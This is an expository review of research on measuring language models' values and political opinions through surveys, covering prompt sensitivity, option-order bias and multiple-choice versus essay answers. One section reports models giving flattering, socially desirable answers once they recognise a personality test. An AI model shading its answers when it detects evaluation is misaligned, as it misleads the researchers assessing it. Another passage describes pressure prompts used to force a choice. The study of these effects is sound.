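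The second influence on intention is the subjective norm, or the pressure she feels from other people. It has the same form, with what each person wants her to do multiplied by her motivation to comply with that person. Armitage and Christian give the example of a man whose mother and new partner both want him to use condoms. Only the partner's wish has much effect, because he has little motivation to comply with his mother.

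This first version, the theory of reasoned action, suited acts that require only a decision. In 1988 Ajzen added perceived behavioral control, a person's sense of how easy the act is for them, and called the result the theory of planned behavior. Perceived control influences intention, and it can also help predict behavior directly, to the extent that the person judges their actual control correctly.

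The theory predicts behavior much better than general attitudes do. A 2001 meta-analysis of 185 studies found that it accounted for 27% of the variance in behavior and 39% of the variance in intentions. By comparison, a correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variance, since the share of variance is the square of the correlation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the theory to language models, gives the figures usually quoted for people: broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behavior, while intentions correlate at about 0.47. In the paper's example, a personality questionnaire has people rate "I see myself as someone who is cautious", whereas an intention question is about flipping cards carefully in one particular card game.

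| Questionnaire measure | Correlation with a specific behavior | Pairs of people ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude to contraception | 0.08 | 53% |
| General attitudes, Wicker's average | 0.15 | 55% |
| Broad personality traits, usual upper limit | 0.20 | 56% |
| Intention to perform the act | 0.47 | 66% |
| Specific attitude to using the pill | 0.57 | 69% |

Questions about a specific behavior predict it better, but each behavior then needs its own questions. A question about one card game is little help in predicting investing or driving. Compatibility also implies that a general attitude should predict a total over many different acts better than it predicts any one of them. Similarly, a cultural alignment score might predict a single reply poorly but still help predict the average of thousands.

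The correlations also don't show what happens to behavior when someone changes the questionnaire answer. Armitage and Christian point out that the theory has ample correlational support but has been tested in very few experiments. All these figures describe differences between people. A researcher who repeats a questionnaire on one model, or compares a dozen models, is correlating differences between runs or between models, so 0.47 is only a rough reference point.

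### Which values show in behavior

Values, as Shalom Schwartz defines them, are even more general than attitudes, so the principle of compatibility implies that no single act should depend heavily on any one value. Research on people is mostly consistent with this. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, by Lee, Bardi and colleagues, describes the relations that others have found between values and behavior as weak to moderate.

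How well people's answers predict their behavior depends on the value being measured. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz conducted three studies of how Schwartz's ten values relate to common, recurrent behaviors. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviors that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Social pressure is one plausible reason for the differences. Most people help their relatives whether or not they rank benevolence high, because others expect it of them, but people aren't expected to seek stimulation through activities like skydiving.

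If that is right, questionnaire scores are least informative about behavior that nearly everyone is expected to show. The same could be true of chat assistants, since developers train them all to be helpful and polite.

Lee and colleagues propose that the relation between a value and behavior also depends on how important the value is to the person. For example, differences in how much people care about tradition should track differences in their behavior more closely among those who care a lot about it than among those who care little. An ordinary correlation averages over both groups, so it may understate how well a value predicts the behavior of people who hold it strongly.

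### Answers nobody gives until they are on the list

Survey researchers have also studied how much the form of a question affects the answer. Schuman and Presser (1977) ran experiments on survey design choices, including whether to list the possible answers. In one, people were asked what they considered important in a job. They mentioned security 13 percent less often in their own words than when it was on a list, according to *Response Alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990; this is Norbert Schwarz, not the psychologist Shalom Schwartz).

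Schwarz and Hippler explain the pattern partly by memory, since recognizing an answer on a list is easier than recalling one for an open question. People answering an open question also leave out what seems too obvious to say or what they suspect the researcher isn't asking about. Seeing such an answer on a list shows them that it is relevant. Hardly anyone reports answers that the designer leaves off the list, even when it ends with "other".

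The same person can answer open and closed questions differently without either answer being false. Someone may value job security but not mention it in response to an open question, or may tick it on a list without having thought of it beforehand. Schwarz and Hippler recommend open questions for finding out what is on people's minds, and closed questions for having people weigh a large set of issues against each other.

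Some critics suspect that open questions measure how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, checked this with American election surveys and found that almost everybody answers them. The few who don't answer seem uninterested in the particular topic rather than unable to answer. Schwarz and Hippler give the critics some support, reporting more missing answers with open questions, particularly among less educated people.

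Smaller changes to the answer options can also affect people's answers. More people take a middle position when the question offers one. The numbers printed on a scale can change how people interpret its labels. German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose one of the equivalent values, from −5 to 0. Follow-up experiments indicated that people read "not at all successful" as an absence of success when it appeared next to a 0, and as failure when it appeared next to a −5.

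Some survey experiments give comparable groups of people different versions of a question. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, stress that these experiments test consistency, not validity. If the results differ, the form of the question affects the answers, but researchers usually can't tell which version is better, because there is no record of people's true opinions to compare the answers with. The best available check on validity is whether the answers relate to other variables as theory predicts.

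Questions about facts have true values, and errors in the answers can be substantial. More people say they voted than election returns show. In a study that Kalton and Schuman describe, conventional methods missed an average of 48% of drunken driving charges. The researchers also tried having a random device pick the question, so that the interviewer didn't know which one the person was answering, but this method still missed 35%.

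### The same person in a questionnaire and in a situation

Most of this research predates language models. Re³Culture, a dataset from October 2026, provides a comparison closer to the one model researchers need, between the values a person ranks high in a questionnaire and those the same person ranks high in a concrete situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each completed Hofstede's module and a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values.

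The participants then chose situations from a prepared pool, keeping only those they rated as realistic, important in their culture and likely to distinguish it from other cultures. For each situation, they picked the relevant values from a list, added any that were missing, ranked them and wrote an answer. This produced responses to more than 6,000 situated questions on topics such as family, work and religion.

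To compare the two rankings, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each value a participant picked to one of Schwartz's ten. They gave the top-ranked value a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. Then they checked whether the participant's questionnaire put each pair of values with unequal weights in the same order. Suppose a participant is asked about moving abroad against her parents' wishes, and she ranks self-direction first and tradition second. If her questionnaire also puts self-direction above tradition, the pair counts as correct.

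The questionnaires predicted the order of about 53% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random ordering. By the conversion used above, that would correspond to a correlation of slightly less than 0.1, although each pair here is two values within one person rather than two people. A participant's own profile predicted the order better than the profiles of people who had answered very differently, so the questionnaire had some predictive value, but it helped very little in predicting which value would come first.

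The weight given to each value depended on the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received an average of 0.201 of the weight and self-direction 0.153. In questions about personal life choices, self-direction received 0.361 and conformity 0.115. A questionnaire profile ranks the two values in one fixed order, so it cannot match the order in both topics.

The 53% probably understates somewhat how well the questionnaire predicts what people do. GPT-5.4 had to put each value label into a single category, though a duty to care for aging parents could count as benevolence, tradition or conformity, and misclassified labels push the result toward chance. The questionnaire also has only about two items per value, so the profile it produces is rough. Finally, the scoring compares only values that the participant picked as relevant, so it doesn't measure how well the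 questionnaire predicts which values she would pick.

The result is also limited because the situated rankings are self-reports too, and nobody observed the participants' behavior. The rankings come mostly from lists prepared separately for each question, and as with job security, a listed value is easier to endorse than one a person has to think of. Some of the reversal between topics may therefore come from differences between the lists. Yao and colleagues sampled for variety of age, gender, region and ethnicity, and don't claim that their samples match the national populations exactly.

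The written answers are also somewhat ambiguous. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first wrote about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. A researcher who recorded only their conclusions would have missed this difference in values.

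## Experiments that change the form of a survey question

Survey experiments on people need a separate group for each version of a question, because anyone who sees more than one may remember the earlier version. A language model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can ask it the same question in dozens of forms and compare the answers. They change the order of the options, their labels, the wording, the scale or the tone of the prompt, and try to keep the question's meaning the same. If the answers change too, the score depends partly on the researchers' choices.

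### The order and labels of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about such things as sex, income and health insurance. As Durmus and colleagues did for GlobalOpinionQA, they recorded the probability that a model gave to each option letter. They then changed the order of the options, so that each answer appeared under each letter equally often, and measured the model's preference for the letter A:

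A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

P("A") is the probability of the letter A averaged over all the orders, and k is the number of options. A model that responds only to the content of the options scores 0.

Suppose a model picks option A with 80% probability, whatever A stands for. On a yes-or-no question, it appears to be 80% in favor when "yes" is listed first and 80% against when "no" is listed first. Its A-bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and averaging over the two orders gives 50% for each answer.

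The real models came close to this. All of them had a substantial A-bias, which was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. When their answers were averaged over the orders, the models without post-training gave nearly equal probabilities to all options, whatever the question. The answers of models with post-training varied more from question to question, but this didn't bring them much closer to Americans' answers. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

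A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most "aligned" with whichever population is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew and World Values Survey questions used in GlobalOpinionQA and in American opinion polls. An earlier study of those polls had reported that pre-trained models best represented people who were moderate, had low incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. These groups had the most evenly spread answers.

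A model has no sex or income, so random answers to census questions are not much of a failing, though this objection doesn't apply to the opinion polls. On those polls, the three models with the most pre-training computation departed from the pattern when the options stayed in their usual order, so the pattern may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

Option order still seems to matter more than most other changes. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of change on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that received its most common answer. On value questions, including some from the World Values Survey, consistency was 0.933 when they swapped in near-synonyms, 0.888 when they paraphrased the instruction, 0.771 when they changed the option labels,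 and 0.328 when they reordered the options. The minimum possible consistency with four options is about 0.25. Consistency under reordering was higher on factual questions, at 0.485.

The 0.328 may be too low. Kamal and colleagues say they translated changed labels back to the original options and tracked the correct answer when they reordered the options of factual questions, but opinion questions have no correct answer to track. If they compared the letters the model chose instead of the options those letters stood for, they would have counted a model that kept its opinion as inconsistent.

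Other recent tests found smaller effects. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models predicted how people with given characteristics would answer World Values Survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions and 22.6% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, reversing the options changed the models' average score by 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. These results are compatible because changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average.

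In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how far the models' agreement with a value changed. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the direction of the change, so the same training could appear to make a model more or less favorable to a value depending on which option came first.

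### Answers that look good

People tend to answer surveys in ways that others will view favorably, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes how psychologists measure this bias by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake." Few people could truthfully agree, so a respondent who accepts many such statements is probably trying to look good.

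Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, used a 100-item personality questionnaire to look for the same bias in models. They varied the number of questions in each prompt and started a new conversation for each batch. As the batch grew from 1 question to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Scores on all five traits moved in the direction people generally prefer, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. A shift of that size would move an average person above about 88% of the population.

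One possible explanation is that the model recognizes the test. When given five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Another is that the model keeps its answers consistent within a batch, so that one flattering answer leads to more. To separate these explanations, Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey and then asked a single question. The shift was about as large as with five questions at once, so recognition alone seems to be enough to cause it.

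A tendency to agree with any statement explains at most part of the effect. When the researchers reversed the wording of every item, so that agreeing became the undesirable answer, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. Larger and more recent models generally shifted more. When the number of questions increased from 1 to 10, the shift was 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4.

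Salecha and colleagues tested personality traits rather than values, but they expect similar results for other questionnaires that are common in training data. In a cultural alignment score, a bias toward answers that make a good impression would make a model look closer to the population whose ideals its training rewarded, because tolerance makes a better impression in some countries and piety in others.

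The number of questions per prompt also differs widely between studies. Tao and colleagues asked each question separately, with their instruction before it, while Libovický asked 143 questions in one conversation. Newer models remain sensitive to such choices. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), where models simulated individual survey respondents, splitting one long prompt into a prompt per questionnaire changed scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. Splitting it further, into a prompt per subscale, changed scores by up to 1.26 standard deviations for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures measure the size of the change, but not whether the answers became more flattering.

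### Reversed scales and cover letters

Khan and colleagues asked whether such effects are large compared with the differences between countries. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature 0, with three runs per question. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that had four ordered options and complete data from 15 countries. They varied the direction of the scale, which ran from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important" or the other way around, and the reply format, which was either a number alone or the text of the option.

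They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, so one step on a four-point scale is 0.33. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114. All five models changed their answers significantly, and the average shift was often above 0.114. A model's answers would shift by about that much if they moved one step in the same direction on a third of the questions. Reversing the scale could therefore move a model further than a typical country is from the average of all 15. Countries at opposite ends of the range are further apart, so such a shift would not necessarily make a model that resembles France resemble Pakistan instead.

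The second experiment replaced opinions with a hiring decision. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters in two tones, one suited to each end of the dimension. The five models then rated the 600 pairs. Khan and colleagues varied four features of the task: whether the model compared two letters or rated each separately, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the model acted as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and whether it gave reasons before its rating.

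| Dimension | Comparing or rating singly | Points on the scale | Role | Reasons or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

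An asterisk means that randomly shuffling the ratings between conditions gave an effect that large less than 1% of the time. The first and last columns are based on the difference between two average ratings, and the middle columns are based on the spread among three, so effect sizes are not strictly comparable across columns.

The number of points on the scale had small effects, at most 0.088. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, but it is not a trivial change of form, because the model can then base its rating on the text it has just written. A hiring manager and a career coach might also reasonably want different things from a letter, although Khan and colleagues chose roles that they thought should agree. The large effects in these columns show that the ratings depend on the task, which does not make them random. A preference for one letter is also hard to interpret, since GPT-4o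 may have written a better letter in one tone than in the other.

Models' choices in concrete scenarios may vary less than their questionnaire answers when only the wording of the prompt changes. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), researchers had five language models each rewrite the prompts for a 40-item values questionnaire and for a set of decisions in scenarios. Across the five versions, the standard deviation was 9.3% of the mean for the questionnaire results and 2.5% for the decisions. These percentages depend partly on how each task is scored.

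### Whether a few dimensions predict the rest

Even a perfectly stable answer is evidence only about the topic of the question. Researchers often describe a model as close to a culture after measuring a few dimensions, assuming it would also be close on the others. Khan and colleagues call this assumption extrapolability.

They divided 65 countries among the five models, 13 to each, and had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from those countries. They then used the k-means algorithm to group countries with similar scores on all six dimensions. They repeated the grouping with every combination of one to five dimensions and compared each result with the original.

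They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of countries belongs together, corrected for the agreement that random groups would produce. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. If the grouping based on all six dimensions puts Japan and South Korea together but the one based on individualism alone separates them, that pair lowers the index for individualism.

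With only a few dimensions, the index was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 as the researchers added more, but part of that rise was inevitable because a grouping based on five dimensions uses five of the full grouping's six inputs. The actual survey scores of the 65 countries followed much the same pattern, as expected if the dimensions measure different things. Knowing that a country is individualist, or that a model portrays it that way, doesn't reveal how it scores on the other five dimensions in the survey or in the model's portrayal.

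Because the models were playing people from particular countries, the test doesn't show whether a model's own default answers on one topic predict its answers on another. Other evidence suggests they often don't. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which two early OpenAI models were typically liberal but conservative on religion. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, gave models 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. The larger models agreed with left-wing positions on the welfare state and a liberal society but with right-wing positions on law and order, and had no clear position on migration.

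### Noise compared with signal

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, by Nguyen and Ahmad, goes a step further than showing that form matters. It offers a way to decide which answers are steady enough to interpret. For each combination of their twelve models and the ten map questions, they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (S + P) / C

S is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the researchers ask the same question ten times with the same prompt. P is the standard deviation across 30 differently worded prompts. C, which they call the cultural signal, is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

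On the ten-point abortion question, GPT-4o had S = 1.03, P = 0.98 and C = 1.46. Its ratio, (S + P)/C, was 1.38, so it failed the test. Of the 117 valid combinations, 49 had a ratio above 1, and 14 had a ratio above 2. The abortion question was the least reliable, and the question about which qualities children should learn was the most reliable.

The number of failures depends on how the formula combines the two kinds of noise. Independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so statisticians usually add their squares and take the square root. That would reduce GPT-4o's ratio on abortion to 0.97, a pass. Nguyen and Ahmad mention this alternative but add the two directly, and describe the sum as a conservative upper bound. An upper bound on the noise makes it easier for a model to fail, so it is conservative for deciding which answers are reliable but not for counting failures.

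The denominator is a bigger problem because the cultural signal, C, contains no information about any country. If all twelve models gave almost the same answer to a question, C would be close to 0 and slight noise would produce a huge ratio, even if that answer were far from the average in Jordan. The ratio therefore shows whether the questionnaire can distinguish these twelve models. Researchers would have to put the spread between countries in the denominator to find out whether the questionnaire can show that a model is closer to Sweden than to Jordan.

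The choice of models also affects the total. Nine of the twelve are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they failed in 40 of 87 valid combinations, which accounts for most of the 49 failures. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed in 9 of 30, and GPT-4o accounted for six of those failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only on the question about national priorities, though its ratios are probably too low, because the researchers recorded no variation between its repeated runs. Size doesn't fully explain the failures, since the small Qwen2.5 3B had none. However, its position is hard to take seriously, because its answers put it at 3.96 on the secular axis, far above the top edge of the researchers' map.

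Prompt tone had some of the most striking effects. Ten of the 30 prompts were neutral, ten were friendly ("Feel free to openly share your view"), and ten, which Nguyen and Ahmad call combative, told the model to be direct or decisive. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral prompts. It moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11.

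Small changes to the questions themselves can also change the answers. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around one model's refusals, the median ratio for that question was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's original wording, "How important is God in your life?" *Measuring the Machine* reports similar problems with earlier models on its World Values Benchmark. Their answers sometimes changed depending on whether "God" was capitalized, and they favored the label "somewhat important" over "moderately important". Their probabilities on ten-point scales were so erratic that the researcher reduced the scales to two options.

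### What recurs across prompts

Many of these changes are only a step or two on the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer on homosexuality under 25 of the prompts than under the first one. Nguyen and Ahmad call these changes sign flips, but they count any different number as one, and the standard deviation of the answers was just 1.23 on a ten-point scale. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports a similar pattern for 249 World Values Survey questions, each asked with eight prompts. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but on 95.5% of them, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its immediate neighbors.

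If most shifts are small, broad leanings can survive even when exact positions change. For example, Nguyen and Ahmad found that models leaned toward the self-expression half of the map under neutral prompts, and friendly and combative tones tended to push the group further in that direction. Mistral started at 3.66, so it would have stayed in that half even if its entire shift of 2.41 had gone the other way. The Economist also gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models in 2026, and most landed in the self-expression half, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article.

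Ceron and colleagues found similar stability in political leanings. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt, paraphrased and negated the statements, and swapped the order of the answer labels. They then kept only the statements on which a model's position held in every test, and every model still agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. The lean is less trustworthy in the two smallest of the six models, which had too few reliable answers on most policy issues to show a consistent position.

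Translation is a stricter test than rewording. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), eight models had to choose between two options in each of 18 dilemmas. Translating the dilemmas into English moved the models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average and reversed two to six of each model's choices. The differences between models changed less, and Claude Opus and Claude Haiku kept the same order in how concentrated their preferences were. The simulated respondents' answers in *Plausible but Not Valid* also differed between Lithuanian and English, by an average of 0.26 points per question. That was about five times the noise between runs, but answers in the two languages correlated at 0.889.

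A claim that a model leans toward self-expression values therefore has much better support than a claim that it is closer to Finland than to Denmark. Even the broad claim rests mostly on one set of questions, usually asked in English.

### How people do on the same tests

People's answers also depend on a question's form, so a shift alone doesn't prove that a model's answers are meaningless. But models' answers don't shift in the same ways as people's. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on five well-known effects of question form. None of the models showed the human pattern on all five, and models' answers also shifted after changes that don't affect people. Survey researchers can correct for many of the effects found in people, but those corrections may not work on a model.

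Ceron and colleagues had six students answer 50 of their policy statements, along with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite of each. They measured agreement between answers to the original and altered statements with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers, 0 for chance-level agreement and −1 for complete reversal. A consistent respondent should score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on negations and opposites.

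| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students on paraphrases. It was far more likely than they were to give the same answer to a statement and its negation, for instance by agreeing with a policy and then agreeing that the policy should not happen. The students were not perfectly consistent either, so part of the difficulty lies in the statements. The comparison included only six students, and all these models date from 2023 or earlier.

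Röttger and colleagues found that paraphrasing a prompt can change a model's score on the Political Compass Test. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* and found that generation settings had little effect. Extra training also shifted the scores, and political text did not shift them differently from politically neutral text. The researchers note that reading mathematical formulas would not change a person's political views.

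### Whether the newest models are steadier

Some of the best evidence on 2026 models comes from *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), which gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated the whole questionnaire ten times. Paraphrasing all the items changed the models' average scores by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores from the two versions correlated at 0.99. These scores are averages over several items and ten runs, so they contain much less noise than a single answer would.

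Their other survey had 42 multiple-choice questions about topics such as human nature and the source of morality, with the options in a new random order each time. Two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. Some of that 22% comes from each model's own inconsistency, so the real differences between models are smaller. Claude Opus 5's answers differed between runs only 5% of the time. Those of DeepSeek V4 Flash, also from 2026, differed 21% of the time, about as often as the answers of two different models.

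So at least one recent model is very steady, but a recent model is not necessarily steady. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not give their surveys to the models from 2023 and 2024 that did badly in earlier experiments, so some of the apparent progress could come from the different questionnaire. Extra reasoning does not reliably help either. *Plausible but Not Valid* raised the reasoning effort of six models from minimal to high, and the overall quality score of their simulated answers rose for three models and fell for the other three.

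## Experiments that compare multiple-choice answers with free text

Rewording a question or reordering its options still leaves a model choosing from a list. Some researchers have instead asked for an essay or advice on the same issue and checked whether the model takes the same side. In the best-known experiment, two models changed sides on about a third of the issues. Later results range from good agreement between the formats to almost none, partly because researchers request and score free text in different ways.

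### When nothing forces a choice

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues compared language models' multiple-choice and free-text answers to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". They had found 12 earlier papers that gave the test to a language model, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers.

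Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models each proposition with its four options and asked for an opinion, without saying that the model had to pick an option. The models were Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced all of them. The Mistral versions picked an option for 75.8% and 71.0% of the propositions, Llama 2 13B for 45.2%, and Llama 2 7B for 6.5%. One version of GPT-3.5 picked an option once. The other three GPT models and Zephyr never did.

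Two of the researchers then read 100 of the answers that had not picked an option. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not hold opinions, but it refused to answer in only 6%. It argued for both sides in 63% and for one side in 22%. A "neutral" option would have covered some of these answers, but not those in which the model said it had no opinion and then argued for one side.

Next, the researchers tried four prompts with increasing pressure. The mildest was "Only answer with the label." The second added that the model had to pick one of the four options, the third that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die. The older Mistral version now picked an option every time, and the GPT-3.5 models did so at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the two plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt mentioned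 a lost job. The GPT-4 models hardly ever complied with any of the prompts. A forced-choice score therefore exists only for models that comply, and a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

The remaining tests used the two most compliant models, the older Mistral 7B and the newer GPT-3.5. Röttger and colleagues kept the prompt about the lost job and asked for the model's opinion in ten ways, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. Mistral's economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5, a distance of 2.9 on the chart. GPT-3.5 moved by 3.0. Both distances are larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral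 when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

### The same propositions as essays

For the free-text condition, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten more prompts. In one, they told the model that it had started a personal blog and was writing a post with its opinion on the proposition. In others, they asked for an opinion piece or a contribution to a podcast. All ten prompts required a clear stance, so that the researchers could compare the texts with the multiple-choice answers.

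GPT-4 labeled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Two researchers labeled 200 of the texts to check its accuracy, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs for 99% of those by Mistral and all of those by GPT-3.5. Labeling errors therefore can't explain much of the results that follow.

In the multiple-choice format, GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most wordings, but it disagreed with them in most of its essays. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

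The essays were not fully stable either. Mistral argued for opposite sides under different prompts on 10 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 13. That is somewhat better than in the multiple-choice format, where the counts were 14 and 23. But a model that objects to nearly everything will look consistent whatever its views are, and Röttger and colleagues point out that the models disagreed with most propositions in their essays.

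### Whether models agree too readily with listed statements

All 19 of GPT-3.5's reversals went from agreement to disagreement. If removing the options had only made the models less predictable, some reversals should have gone the other way. If each reversal had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of this result would have been about 1 in 524,000. At least one of the formats must therefore push answers in a particular direction.

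One possible explanation is that the multiple-choice format produces agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Negating the statements can reveal this bias. Ceron and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B sometimes agreed with both a policy and its negation. Hartmann and colleagues, one of the teams in Röttger's review, gave GPT-3.5 a negated version of the whole test. Its position stayed left-libertarian but moved much closer to the center. A model with no agreement bias would have stayed in the same position, and one that always agreed would have moved to the opposite side, so the result suggests that GPT-3.5's answers reflected both opinion and agreement bias.

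*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader study by Meyer and colleagues, which covered 56 chat models and 29 personality and attitude questionnaires. Many questionnaires contain some statements that count toward a trait and others that count against it. People who agree more with the first kind usually agree less with the second, and the correlations in the human samples ran from −0.69 to −0.82. Models that agreed more with the first kind also tended to agree more with the second, with correlations from +0.61 to +0.81.

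The essay format may also bias responses, but toward disagreement. The propositions are blunt ("all authority should be questioned"), an essay has room to object to the exaggeration, and opinion writing tends to argue against something. Of the 200 texts that the researchers labeled, 79% disagreed with the proposition. Essays on the negated propositions would help separate real disagreement from a tendency to object. A model that really rejects a proposition should argue for its negation, while one that merely tends to object would argue against both. The experiment did not include such essays, so its results support agreement bias but don't show how much of the reversal that bias explains.

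Most of the reversals on economic propositions moved the models to the right (66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral), and most of those on social propositions moved them toward the libertarian end (84.6% and 69.2%). But these shifts partly reflect which propositions the models had agreed with in the first place. A model that stops agreeing with left-wing statements will appear to move right, even if it would have objected just as readily to right-wing statements.

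### Stances and the reasons for them

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *LLM Tropes*. They collected 156,240 answers to the same 62 propositions from Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Zephyr and OLMo. Their 420 prompts combined different instructions with personas such as a far-left person, an 81-year-old or a Dane. Some instructions listed the four options, while others left the form of the answer open and did not require a stance.

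Without a persona, Llama 3 mostly agreed with the propositions when it saw the options. In free text, it more often disagreed, refused or stayed neutral. This resembles the earlier one-way pattern, but here the model did not have to take a side, so the demand for a stance is unlikely to be the only cause of the disagreement. These labels are less certain because a small Mistral model assigned them, and it was right on 87% of a hand-labeled sample.

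Wright and colleagues measured the gap between formats by adding up the absolute differences in the shares of answers that agreed, disagreed or did neither, then halving the sum. If the shares were 80%, 10% and 10% with options and 40%, 40% and 20% in free text, the gap would be (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-wing personas had much smaller gaps than the others in all six models. Wright and colleagues take this as further evidence of a left-leaning default. The difference could also arise if models pick a far-right option on request but are reluctant to write a far-right text.

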